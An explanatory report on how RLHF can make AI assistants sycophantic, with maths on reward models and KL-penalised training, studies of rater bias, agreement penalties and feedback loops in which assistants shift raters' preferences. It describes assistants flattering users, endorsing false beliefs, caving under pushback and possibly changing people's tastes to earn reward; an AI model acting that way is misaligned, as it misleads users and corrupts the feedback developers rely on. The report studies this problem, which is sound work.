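# Agreeable AI assistants and the changing preferences of the people who rate them

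## How people's ratings train an assistant, and how the assistant could change the raters

Companies train AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini partly on people's judgments of their answers. A rater compares two answers, or presses thumbs up or thumbs down on one, and the developer adjusts the assistant to produce more of what raters liked. A known risk of this method is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or flattering a user beyond what the facts or good judgment warrant. A less familiar worry is that months of using an agreeable assistant could make people less willing to accept disagreement. Their later ratings would then favour agreement more strongly, and training on those ratings would make the next assistant even more agreeable.

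Suppose a woman who runs a café asks an AI assistant about her plan to open a second one with the first café's profit. She has left her own wages out of the costs, and once she counts them there is no profit. She gets two answers. One praises her ambition and offers to help her choose a site, and the other points out the missing wages. As a newcomer to AI, she has, say, a 40% chance of preferring the praise. After six months of daily use of an assistant that has called all her ideas good, she compares a similar pair of answers about a similar plan, and the chance is now 60%. The developer sees only which answer she picked each time, not these probabilities.

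The praising answer is sycophantic because the plan is bad. The same words about a sound plan would be ordinary encouragement, so sycophancy is awkward to measure: someone has to decide how much agreement the case deserved. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) count only answers that endorse a false belief the user has stated or implied. They note that other researchers also count emotional validation, avoidance of pushback and excessive praise, and this report uses that broader definition. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature and no agreed definition. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

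### From a choice to a trained assistant

The usual way to train an assistant on people's ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) applied it to language models, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) used it to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Before RLHF, a model usually goes through pre-training, where it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and then supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers.

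Preference labels come next. Each one records that a rater preferred one answer to another, or approved or disapproved of a single answer. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), describes collecting labels during live conversations, in which a worker wrote a message, chose between two replies and continued from the chosen one. Workers could also indicate how strong their preference was, but the team dropped the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. Such a label holds very little information. Nathan Lambert points out in his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winning answer need not even be correct, only better than the alternative.

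To turn such choices into a score, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry rule. Each answer has a reward *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises an answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. A preference share *p* also implies a reward difference of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If every rater chose as the café owner did when she was new, the praise would earn about 0.41 less than the correction. If every rater chose as she does six months later, after a shift of 20 percentage points, the praise would earn about 0.41 more.

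The reward model is a language model that outputs a single number, the predicted reward. Developers fit it to make the observed choices as probable as possible under the rule, by minimising the average of −ln *P*(winner ≻ loser) over all the labelled pairs. The choices come from many people, so one café owner who changes her mind hardly affects the model, but thousands of people changing in the same direction do.

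In the last stage the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For a prompt *x*, the training looks for the distribution of answers π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where π₀ is the model at the start of this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)) over the new model's own answers, and it grows as the new model departs from the old one. The coefficient λ sets the price of departing. (Shapira and colleagues write it as 1/β, so that a larger β means harder optimisation.)

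The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those that raters saw. Bai and colleagues demonstrated this problem by splitting their labels in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. When they trained an assistant against one model and scored it with the other, the two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores. The KL penalty is sometimes weak, though. Bai and colleagues set λ at 0.001 and thought the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". It also keeps the assistant close to its starting model, which helps little if that model already agrees too much. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model.

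### Who the raters are and why they come back

Paid annotators supplied the labels for the early systems. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, and the contractors agreed with one another on the better answer about 73% of the time. The contractors mostly judged replies to prompts that customers had written, and Ouyang and colleagues worried that a contractor might misread what the customer wanted. This arrangement may help against sycophancy, because a contractor reading about a stranger's café has no pride at stake. The Anthropic workers rated replies to their own messages, so a reply could flatter the person rating it. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes the prompt should also rate the answers, and traces the idea of separating the two roles to guard against sycophancy to the researcher John Schulman.

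Other raters are unpaid. On the public site Arena, volunteers vote between two models' answers and may declare a tie. Ordinary users press thumbs up or down, or sometimes see two answers in ChatGPT and pick one. According to Lambert, whether a company trains on such clicks or only uses them to compare models depends on the application. Ordinary users seem the most exposed of all raters to the suspected effect, because they rate the same assistant they consult about their own lives.

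The same people can also judge successive versions of an assistant. As the assistant changes, its answers differ from those in the old labels, so developers want fresh labels on answers from the current model or a closely related one. Ziegler and colleagues described retraining the reward model periodically on new samples. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the collecting and training steps "can be iterated continuously", though most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues made roughly weekly updates to the models that workers talked to, each time fitting new reward models to the old and new labels together. When the team first assessed the workers, roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data, and the team kept a selected group on throughout the project. Lambert writes that labels in commercial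 contracts typically arrive in weekly batches, over six weeks in his example.

Mixing old labels with new ones should slow any feedback loop between the assistant and its raters, since a changed rater's latest choices are only part of the data. In the Anthropic project, 22,000 of about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons came from the weekly updated models. When the team found smaller gaps between models than in an earlier test, they named a change in how they generated answers as the main difference. They added that the mix of workers or "crowdworker expectations" might also have changed, since the workers had by then mostly been talking to better models. They did not try to separate these explanations, and the remark was not about agreement in particular.

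### How much human feedback counts in 2026

Developers now train assistants on other signals as well as human labels. Anthropic trains its Claude models towards a long statement of values, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe in *Claude's Constitution* as playing "a crucial role in our training process". In the company's Constitutional AI method, a model replaces some of the human judges by judging answers against written principles. Elsewhere, developers grade answers against rubrics, or lists of criteria. No automatic check can settle whether advice about a second café is right, and *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preference judgments as the two dominant forms of supervision in such areas.

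Large developers still collect people's preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) says the company uses crowd workers for "preference selection" and other tasks. Anthropic's notice on model training says it may also train on conversations that users submit as feedback or opt in to share. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for post-training, the stages after pre-training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions from ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs, along with synthetic data from three earlier GPT-5 models and material from vendors and professionals. It does not specify what role users' ratings play.

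People's ratings still shape assistants, but it is harder to say how much. Sharma, McCain and colleagues, a team that includes Anthropic researchers, write in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that human feedback "continues to play a central role in post-training". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also reports that most providers depend heavily on RLHF, and criticizes how little they disclose. But Manning, which publishes the print edition of Lambert's book, describes AI-generated data as "increasingly replacing human annotation", and Lambert says that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models.

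Human raters' preferences can still influence an assistant trained on AI-generated feedback. A judge model trained on human labels can pass the preferences in those labels on to the next assistant, and synthetic data from an agreeable model can make the next assistant agreeable too. In both cases, the agreeableness would persist without any change in the raters' preferences.

### The four steps of the loop

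The suspected loop needs four things to be true.

1. Raters favour agreement, choosing the praise more often than its merits justify.
2. Training amplifies that preference, so that the assistant agrees more than it did before.
3. Exposure to the assistant makes raters favour agreement more than they used to.
4. The changed raters' labels enter the next round of training.

Steps 1 and 2 can produce a sycophantic assistant even if no one's tastes change. For step 1, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed Anthropic's helpfulness labels and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer was preferred, although the labels also led reward models to favour truthful answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) somewhat weakens the case that ratings reward sycophancy. Across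 three datasets, the preferred answers were only a little more validating on average, ties were common, and the biggest margins were often in cases where agreement was appropriate.

For step 2, Shapira and colleagues prove when optimisation amplifies agreement, but the empirical evidence is more mixed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, on three benchmarks. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training, so raters are not the only cause. It is less clear how far this result applies to the big commercial assistants. Lambert notes that no open model comes with fully open human preference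 data and that many teams use AI feedback instead, so the preference stage in these models may reflect few human raters. Yang and colleagues also followed only one pass through training, whereas the loop needs several.

Step 3 turns a bias into a loop. It involves an induced preference shift, which is a change in a person's preferences that the system itself has caused. This is different from a liking for agreement that the person already had. If the café owner had a 60% chance of choosing praise on her first day and has the same chance six months later, the assistant has not changed her preference. An assistant can also grow more agreeable from version to version without any change in its raters. When developers start each round from the last model and measure the KL penalty against it, even a constant preference can push the assistant a little further every time.

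Ratings can shift because the pool of raters changes, even if no rater's preferences do. Suppose 50 raters always choose praise and 50 always choose correction, and 30 of the second group get fed up with a flattering assistant and leave. Praise's share of the votes then rises from 50% to 71%. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions became more common in feedback that Claude users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, but they warn that a shift in who gives feedback could explain the trend. Working conditions can also affect how raters judge. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that conditions which annotators share may bias them all in the same direction, in which case checking whether they agree will not reveal the bias. The term "rater drift" covers all such changes in the standards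 that raters apply, whatever the cause.

A changed preference also differs from a changed belief. After six months, the café owner may have come to believe that owners need not count their own wages, because the assistant never objected. In that case, she still wants accurate advice and picks the praise because she thinks it is accurate. Or she may know the wages are missing and prefer not to hear about it. She gives the same label in both cases, so training treats them alike. One way to tell them apart is to explain the accounts to her and let her choose again. If she goes back to choosing the correction, her belief was at least part of the problem. The remedy depends on the difference, because information can correct a false belief but may not change a dislike of criticism.

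Because of these look-alikes, each step needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can test step 1 with existing preference datasets, or with experiments in which people rate agreeable and critical answers in a single session. Asking people what they want is a poor substitute because what they say may not match what they prefer in use, as *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cautions. To test step 2, researchers can compare a model before and after preference training, or train copies of it on labels that differ only in how much they favour agreement.

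To test step 3, researchers would randomly assign people to use either an agreeable assistant or a franker one for weeks, and track who drops out. Everyone would judge the same fixed set of answers before and after, because otherwise a change in ratings might only reflect a change in the answers. Testing step 4 requires developers' records of whose labels entered which training round, how long those people had used the assistant, and how much weight their labels received. An episode such as the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 can show that user feedback shaped an assistant, but not that the assistant had first changed its users. Researchers can use mathematical models and simulations to work out what would happen if all four steps held. To observe the whole loop, they would have to follow the same raters through at least two rounds of training, with a comparison group whose assistant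 did not flatter them.

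## How a small shift in raters' judgments grows in training

Training can make an assistant more agreeable than its raters' preferences would suggest, even if those preferences never change and the reward model predicts them perfectly. Reinforcement learning shifts probability towards answers with higher reward, rather than matching the proportion of raters who prefer each answer. When the KL penalty is weak, a slightly higher reward for agreeable answers can make the assistant much more likely to give them.

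### When optimisation raises agreement

For each prompt *x*, the RLHF objective with a KL penalty of strength λ has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

Here *Z*(*x*) is the average of *e*^(*r*/λ) over the starting model π₀'s answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore multiplies the odds between any two answers by *e*^(Δ*r*/λ), where Δ*r* is the difference between their rewards, so halving λ squares this factor.

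Shapira and colleagues use this solution to work out when training increases agreement with a user's false belief. Let *A* be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Their first theorem gives the change in the probability of agreement:

$$P^*(A=1) - P_0(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(A,\; e^{r/\lambda}\right)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive when the starting model's agreeing answers tend to have larger exponential weights than its other answers. Since *Z* is always positive, agreement on that prompt rises exactly when the covariance is positive.

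Because *A* takes only two values, the right-hand side also equals *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)/*Z*. Here *p* is the starting probability of agreement, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average values of *e*^(*r*/λ) among agreeing and correcting answers. Shapira and colleagues find the factor *p*(1 − *p*) somewhat reassuring, because it is close to zero when the starting model almost never endorses the false belief. But this reassurance depends on agreeing and correcting answers earning fairly similar rewards. If the model agrees 1% of the time but *m*₁ is a thousand times *m*₀, training raises agreement to 91%.

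A simpler test works when optimisation is weak, meaning λ is large. The weight *e*^(*r*/λ) is then roughly 1 + *r*/λ, so agreement changes by roughly *p*(1 − *p*)/λ times the amount by which the mean reward of agreeing answers exceeds that of correcting ones. The mean-gap condition is that agreeing answers have the higher mean reward. When it holds, sufficiently weak optimisation makes agreeing answers more common.

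Average reward is a poorer guide when optimisation is strong, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues construct a case of this kind. For illustration, suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 90% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 10% are excellent and have a reward of 2. The mean reward is then 1 for agreement and 0.2 for corrections. Starting from an even split, training with λ = 1 raises agreement to 62%. Stronger optimisation, with λ = 0.1, reduces agreement to below 0.1%, because the few excellent corrections receive nearly all the weight.

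Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the assistant write *N* answers and returning the one with the highest reward. For this best-of-*N* method, the change in agreement is

$$N \cdot \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(A,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

where *U* is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one. With *N* = 16, an answer at the 95th percentile becomes about seven times as likely to appear, while a median answer almost never does. Only the order of the scores matters here, so a tiny lead in reward counts as much as a big one if it puts the same answers on top.

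### How raters' choices bias the reward

These results take the reward as given. To connect it to the raters, Shapira and colleagues define a measure of labeler bias. They consider pairs in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it, take the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer, convert it to log-odds, and average over such pairs:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

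Here *y*₁ is a response that agrees with the user and *y*₀ is one that corrects the user, both drawn from the starting model. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule and there are enough labels, *B* equals the mean reward for agreeing responses minus the mean reward for correcting ones. A positive *B* therefore means that the reward model scores agreement higher on average and that weak optimisation will make agreement more common.

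Because *B* averages log-odds, it can be negative even when praise wins most comparisons. Suppose that 80% of the answers praising the café owner's plan are measured in tone and beat a correction 70% of the time, while the other 20% gush and win only 2% of the time. Praise then wins 56% of the comparisons, but *B* is about −0.10 because the strongly negative log-odds of the gushing answers outweigh the mildly positive log-odds of the rest. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any win rate below 100% for the agreeing answers.

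A negative *B* does little to stop praise from increasing in this example, though. If the corrections all have the same reward, praise falls only when optimisation is extremely weak. At any λ below about 17, training moves the assistant towards the measured praise, which scores above the corrections, and total praise goes up. With λ = 1, an even split becomes 65% praise, whereas a developer who checked only the mean rewards would expect praise to fall.

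Real choices may also not follow the Bradley-Terry rule. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which *B* is about 0.32 but the fitted reward model gives agreement a mean reward about 0.07 lower. They prove that a large enough *B* rules this out. For instance, if the true and predicted probabilities all lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, then any *B* above 0.22 guarantees a reward that favours agreement. That threshold corresponds to a preference of about 55.5%.

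Raters may have this bias because they like a supportive tone even when they do not share the user's belief, or because they hold the same false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause makes the bias strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they did not test this.

### Tests on real reward models

To see how common biased rewards are, Shapira and colleagues took questions from factual benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they had a model write 128 answers, half with instructions to support the user's stance and half with instructions to put accuracy first. They then scored the answers using three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

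The agreeing answers had a higher mean reward than the correcting answers on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was slightly larger for the challenges than for the suggestions. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. The measured gaps may partly reflect style, since an answer written with instructions to be supportive may also sound more confident or cheerful, and the team did not control for length or sentiment.

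The second experiment tested whether the gap predicts how optimisation affects agreement. The researchers sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-*N* to answers from a different model. As *N* grew, agreement with the false belief rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A version of that model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. Because the experiments began with finished reward models, they test how reward affects behaviour but do not show how much of the gap came from the raters.

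Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested that earlier link on a small scale in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They wrote 100 questions that express an opinion ("Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?") and made pairs of answers that differed mainly in how much they flattered the user. People chose the more sycophantic answer about half the time, and four reward models did so at a similar rate, though the models disagreed with the human majority on many individual pairs. In this test, at least, fitting the reward model did not much increase the overall preference for flattery, so any amplification would happen mainly in the optimisation stage.

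A reward gap can arise without any biased rater. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined the preference stage of OLMo 3, which applies DPO to pairs of answers written by AI models. The model abandoned a correct answer under pushback 12% of the time before this stage and 32% after it. In nearly half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a small Qwen3 model. The large model gave in to pushback 22.5 times as often as the small one. When the team trained on those pairs with the labels reversed, the rate at which the trained model abandoned correct answers fell to 0.6%.

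The training data contained no explicit examples of caving in. The student model seems to have picked up a slight but general difference between the two models that wrote the answers, across thousands of harmless examples. The mathematics helps explain this. If one model writes all the winning answers and another writes all the losing ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of how many times likelier the first model is than the second to write a given answer. Anything the first model does more often, including agreeing, then earns a higher reward. Shapira and colleagues suggest that their analysis supports replacing human feedback with rules or oversight by models. The OLMo result is a reason for caution, since AI-generated preferences produced the same fault.

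The measured increase depends on the test. Yang and colleagues challenged answers about mathematics and medicine with increasingly forceful rebuttals and found that the preference stage raised the figure for the same OLMo model only from 60.5% to 63.8%. For Tülu 3, both teams found a decrease.

### When some of the raters shift

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk work out what happens when stress has shifted raters' preferences before training begins. The same arithmetic applies to raters whose preferences have shifted because they have grown used to agreement.

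Let *p*₀ be the original chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B. If a fraction *f* of the labels come from people whose chance has moved by δ, the average over all labels is

$$\bar p = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,(p_0 + \delta) = p_0 + f\delta$$

The café owner's preference for praise moved by 20 percentage points. If 15% of the labels come from people who have changed as much as she has, the average moves by 3 points. Random errors cancel in a large sample, but these errors are all in the same direction, so collecting ten times as many labels from the same mix of raters only gives a more exact estimate of the shifted average.

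Raters who work for the same company or use the same assistant may also have correlated judgments. Correlation leaves the expected average alone: the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, whether or not the parts are independent. What it reduces is precision, since a second rater who tends to repeat the first adds little new information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction from survey statistics, in which clusters of *n* raters with correlation ρ inflate the variance by a factor of

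$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters giving one label each provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The standard error of a preference near 50% grows from 1.6 percentage points to 7.2. A 3-point shift would be just about detectable if the raters were independent, but with the clustering it would be too small to distinguish from noise. These values are illustrative, as nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

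If raters were indifferent between praise and correction and now choose praise 53% of the time, the reward difference rises from zero to ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. With λ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of praise by *e*^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. An assistant that would have split its answers evenly between praise and correction now gives praise about 77% of the time.

The result depends heavily on λ and on the starting model. The table shows the effect of the same 3-point shift under different penalties, for a model that starts out praising half the time and one that starts out praising a tenth of the time.

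| λ | Odds of praise multiplied by | Praise, starting from 50% | Praise, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% | 55% |
| 0.01 | 165,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out a special case in the first row. With λ = 1 and an even starting split, the trained model reproduces the raters' proportions. They also show that with no penalty, the model always gives the answer the majority prefers, even if that majority is only 51%. They call this loss of minority preferences "preference collapse".

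The effect also depends on the size of the original majority, because the same shift in percentage points changes the log-odds more near 0% or 100%. A move from 90% to 93% changes the reward difference by 0.39, over three times as much as a move from 50% to 53%. With λ = 0.1, that multiplies the odds that the assistant agrees by about 49. A three-point drift therefore changes the reward difference most where nearly all raters already prefer agreement, although an assistant that already agrees almost every time has little room left to change.

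All these figures describe an ideal optimum for two fixed answers. A real reward model has to fit many thousands of pairs at once and may blur a small shift, and real training usually ends well short of the optimum. Bai and colleagues' λ of 0.001, for example, would turn a reward difference of 0.12 into a factor of *e*^120, which cannot be a realistic forecast of an assistant's behavior. Xiao and colleagues mention stopping early as one way to limit the distortion, but this does not remove it, because training still moves toward the same optimum. The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. The calculation suggests that a shift too small to notice in the labels could be obvious in the assistant, but how often that happens in practice has to be measured.

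### A penalty on agreement

If biased labels are hard to avoid, a developer could instead correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues ask for the least disruptive correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. They consider every model that agrees with such beliefs no more than the starting model does, and pick the one closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary training would have produced. They prove that there is exactly one such model, and that a developer can reach it by subtracting a fixed amount *c* from the reward of each answer that endorses a false belief:

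$$c = \max\left\{0,\; \lambda \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the two-answer example, *c* is 0.12, exactly the unwanted reward difference, and praise returns from 77% to 50%. When ordinary training would not increase agreement, *c* is zero and nothing changes. Because all agreeing answers lose the same amount of reward, their odds relative to one another stay as ordinary training would have set them, and the same is true among the correcting answers. The model therefore keeps what raters taught it about clarity or tone within each group. Since calculating *c* for each prompt would take a lot of computation, Shapira and colleagues also derive a single value for all prompts, which holds agreement steady on average but may let it rise on some of them.

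They did not train a model with this penalty. The nearest test is an earlier one by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a simple classifier on a reward model's internal activations to score how sycophantic an answer was, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. They then asked for feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers by the original reward made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely, while choosing by the corrected reward made it follow that opinion less closely. This shows that a penalty can work under moderate pressure. Reinforcement learning applies much more pressure to find answers that fool the classifier, and Papadatos and Freedman warn that such classifiers can be brittle.

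The detector is difficult to build because it has to recognise agreement, which may be no more than selective emphasis, and also determine that the belief is false. In the café owner's case, it would have to detect the missing wages. A developer with a detector that good could reward correct advice instead, so the penalty is most practical for factual questions with known answers and least practical for personal advice. Using another AI as the detector is also risky. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had three commercial models choose between their pairs of answers, the models picked the more sycophantic one about 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people. Picking the better answer is a different task from spotting agreement, but a developer would want to check such a detector against human judgment.

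A detector that wrongly flags warranted agreement would teach the assistant to be stubborn. In theory the penalty applies only to agreement with false beliefs, but existing methods have trouble distinguishing this from warranted agreement. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that interventions that make a model resist unsupported pressure often make it less willing to revise an answer when the user offers real evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) similarly finds that models that adopt a user's position more readily also adopt positions from reliable sources more readily.

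Penalising one feature may encourage others. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a penalty on length. Its answers shortened from 204 to 170 tokens on average, but it also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training caused neither change. They did not test a penalty on agreement, but they found that, among answers to people who had behaved badly, those endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter, so pushing a model away from agreement might make it wordier. They also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot reveal such side effects, and recommend measuring several features in the answers the model gives after training.

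Even with a perfect detector, developers still have to choose which model to compare against. Like the KL penalty, this one helps little if the starting model already agrees too much. Yang and colleagues found that SmolLM3 abandoned correct answers under pressure 53.4% of the time before preference training and 48.0% afterwards. On average, there was no increase for a single penalty to remove, yet the model still gave in almost half the time. Comparing against a model from an earlier stage of training does not reliably help. Before supervised fine-tuning, SmolLM3 was much less sycophantic on a test of social advice (41.2%, against 76.6% afterwards), but it gave in to rebuttals more often. Researchers also disagree about whether models are sycophantic straight after pre-training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one early finding that they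 are did not replicate on OpenAI's base models.

The derivation works for any target between 0% and 100%, so a developer could choose a ceiling instead of inheriting one, though someone would have to decide what it should be. In the two-answer example, reducing praise for the bad plan to 10% requires a penalty of about 0.34 instead of 0.12.

The choice of baseline matters most when training happens in rounds. Suppose the raters keep their 53% preference, λ stays at 0.1, and each round starts from the model that the last one produced. Praise rises from 50% to 77% after one round, 92% after two and 97% after three. Three rounds at λ = 0.1 have the same effect as one round at a third of that value. If the developer instead measures the KL penalty against the original model in every round, praise stays at 77%. An agreement penalty that compares each model with the one before it can stop further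 increases, but it doesn't remove the agreement that earlier rounds added.

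## Mathematical models in which assistant and raters change each other

In the calculations above, training could push an assistant towards agreement round after round, but the raters did not change. A feedback loop also requires the raters to change in response to what the assistant shows them.

Machine learning already has a general theory of models that alter the data they later learn from. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the applicant more interest because of it, and so makes default more likely. They write *D*(θ) for the data that people produce once a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining fits the next model to the data that the last one brought about:

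$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

where the loss ℓ measures the model's error. A stable model is one that this step returns unchanged, because no other model would do better on the data it produces. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\, \ell(z;\theta) \qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

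Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for raters. Suppose a model predicts the chance that raters will approve of a praising answer. Without the assistant's influence, they approve 70% of the time. But the assistant praises more when predicted approval is higher, and raters get a little used to it, so each point by which the prediction exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to their approval. A prediction of 70% therefore leads to an approval rate of 74%. Repeated retraining moves the prediction to 74%, then to 74.8%, and eventually to the stable point of 75%, where prediction and outcome match.

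The optimal prediction is 83.3%. Approval is then 76.7%, so the model is wrong by nearly 7 points, but its mean squared error is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 at the stable point. The error is lower because approval has moved further from 50%, which makes each rating easier to predict. Neither point shows what is good for the raters, because the stable point is only where retraining stops changing the model, and the optimum is accurate partly because the model has changed the raters.

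Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal points are close together. If one of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Large neural networks do not have such a loss function, so the theory's definitions are useful for AI assistants, but its guarantees do not apply to them.

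### Repeated training when the raters stay the same

Repeated rounds of RLHF can improve an assistant if the raters' standards don't change. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a small language model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a much larger reward model in place of human raters. In each round they collected new labels on the latest model's answers and fitted a new reward model. The gap between the fitted reward and the simulated rater's true reward narrowed with each round, although most methods gained little after the third.

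Pooling the labels from all rounds and restarting the assistant from its original supervised model each time worked best. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest model instead, it often could not recover from earlier over-optimisation. Both choices might also slow a feedback loop in which the raters change, but pooling protects less with each round. If every round adds the same number of labels, those from the first round make up a quarter of the pool after four rounds and a tenth after ten.

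A feedback loop can also go wrong when raters don't change. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study how an assistant's answers determine which answers raters label, and therefore what the next reward model learns. If the current reward model overrates some kind of poor answer, ordinary training makes that answer more common, and retraining on the resulting data can reinforce the error instead of removing it. They call this alignment collapse.

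Their analysis compares ordinary training with training that takes the next reward model into account. The second kind maximises

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\, I(x,y) \rangle$$

Here *I*(*x*,*y*) is the direction in which an extra copy of the answer would move the reward model's parameters, and *ḡ* is the direction that would raise the assistant's average reward. Standard RLHF omits the last term. In a simplified version of Gauthier and colleagues' correction, that term lowers the score of answers that the reward model scores too high and raises the score of those it scores too low. Developers don't know the true value of an answer, so Gauthier and colleagues also tried a substitute that compares two successive reward models. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the score was probably too high, and the correction lowers it further.

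They tested both versions on a model with about a billion parameters, using a frozen copy of the model to supply the preferences. Another AI model judged the answers to 817 TruthfulQA questions. Excluding ties, the version with access to the true preferences beat standard training 63.2% of the time. The version without access beat it 54.6% of the time, with 374 ties.

The correction treats the raters as a fixed standard. If exposure had made them fonder of praise, the newest reward model would score praise higher than the previous one did, and the substitute correction would give praise a bonus as if it had been underrated. Training an assistant for its future reward also becomes riskier when people can change, because the assistant could get more reward by shifting their tastes.

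### A model with changing preferences

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, allow people's preferences to change. Their model has three rules, which apply to any kind of output, including answers, images and news stories.

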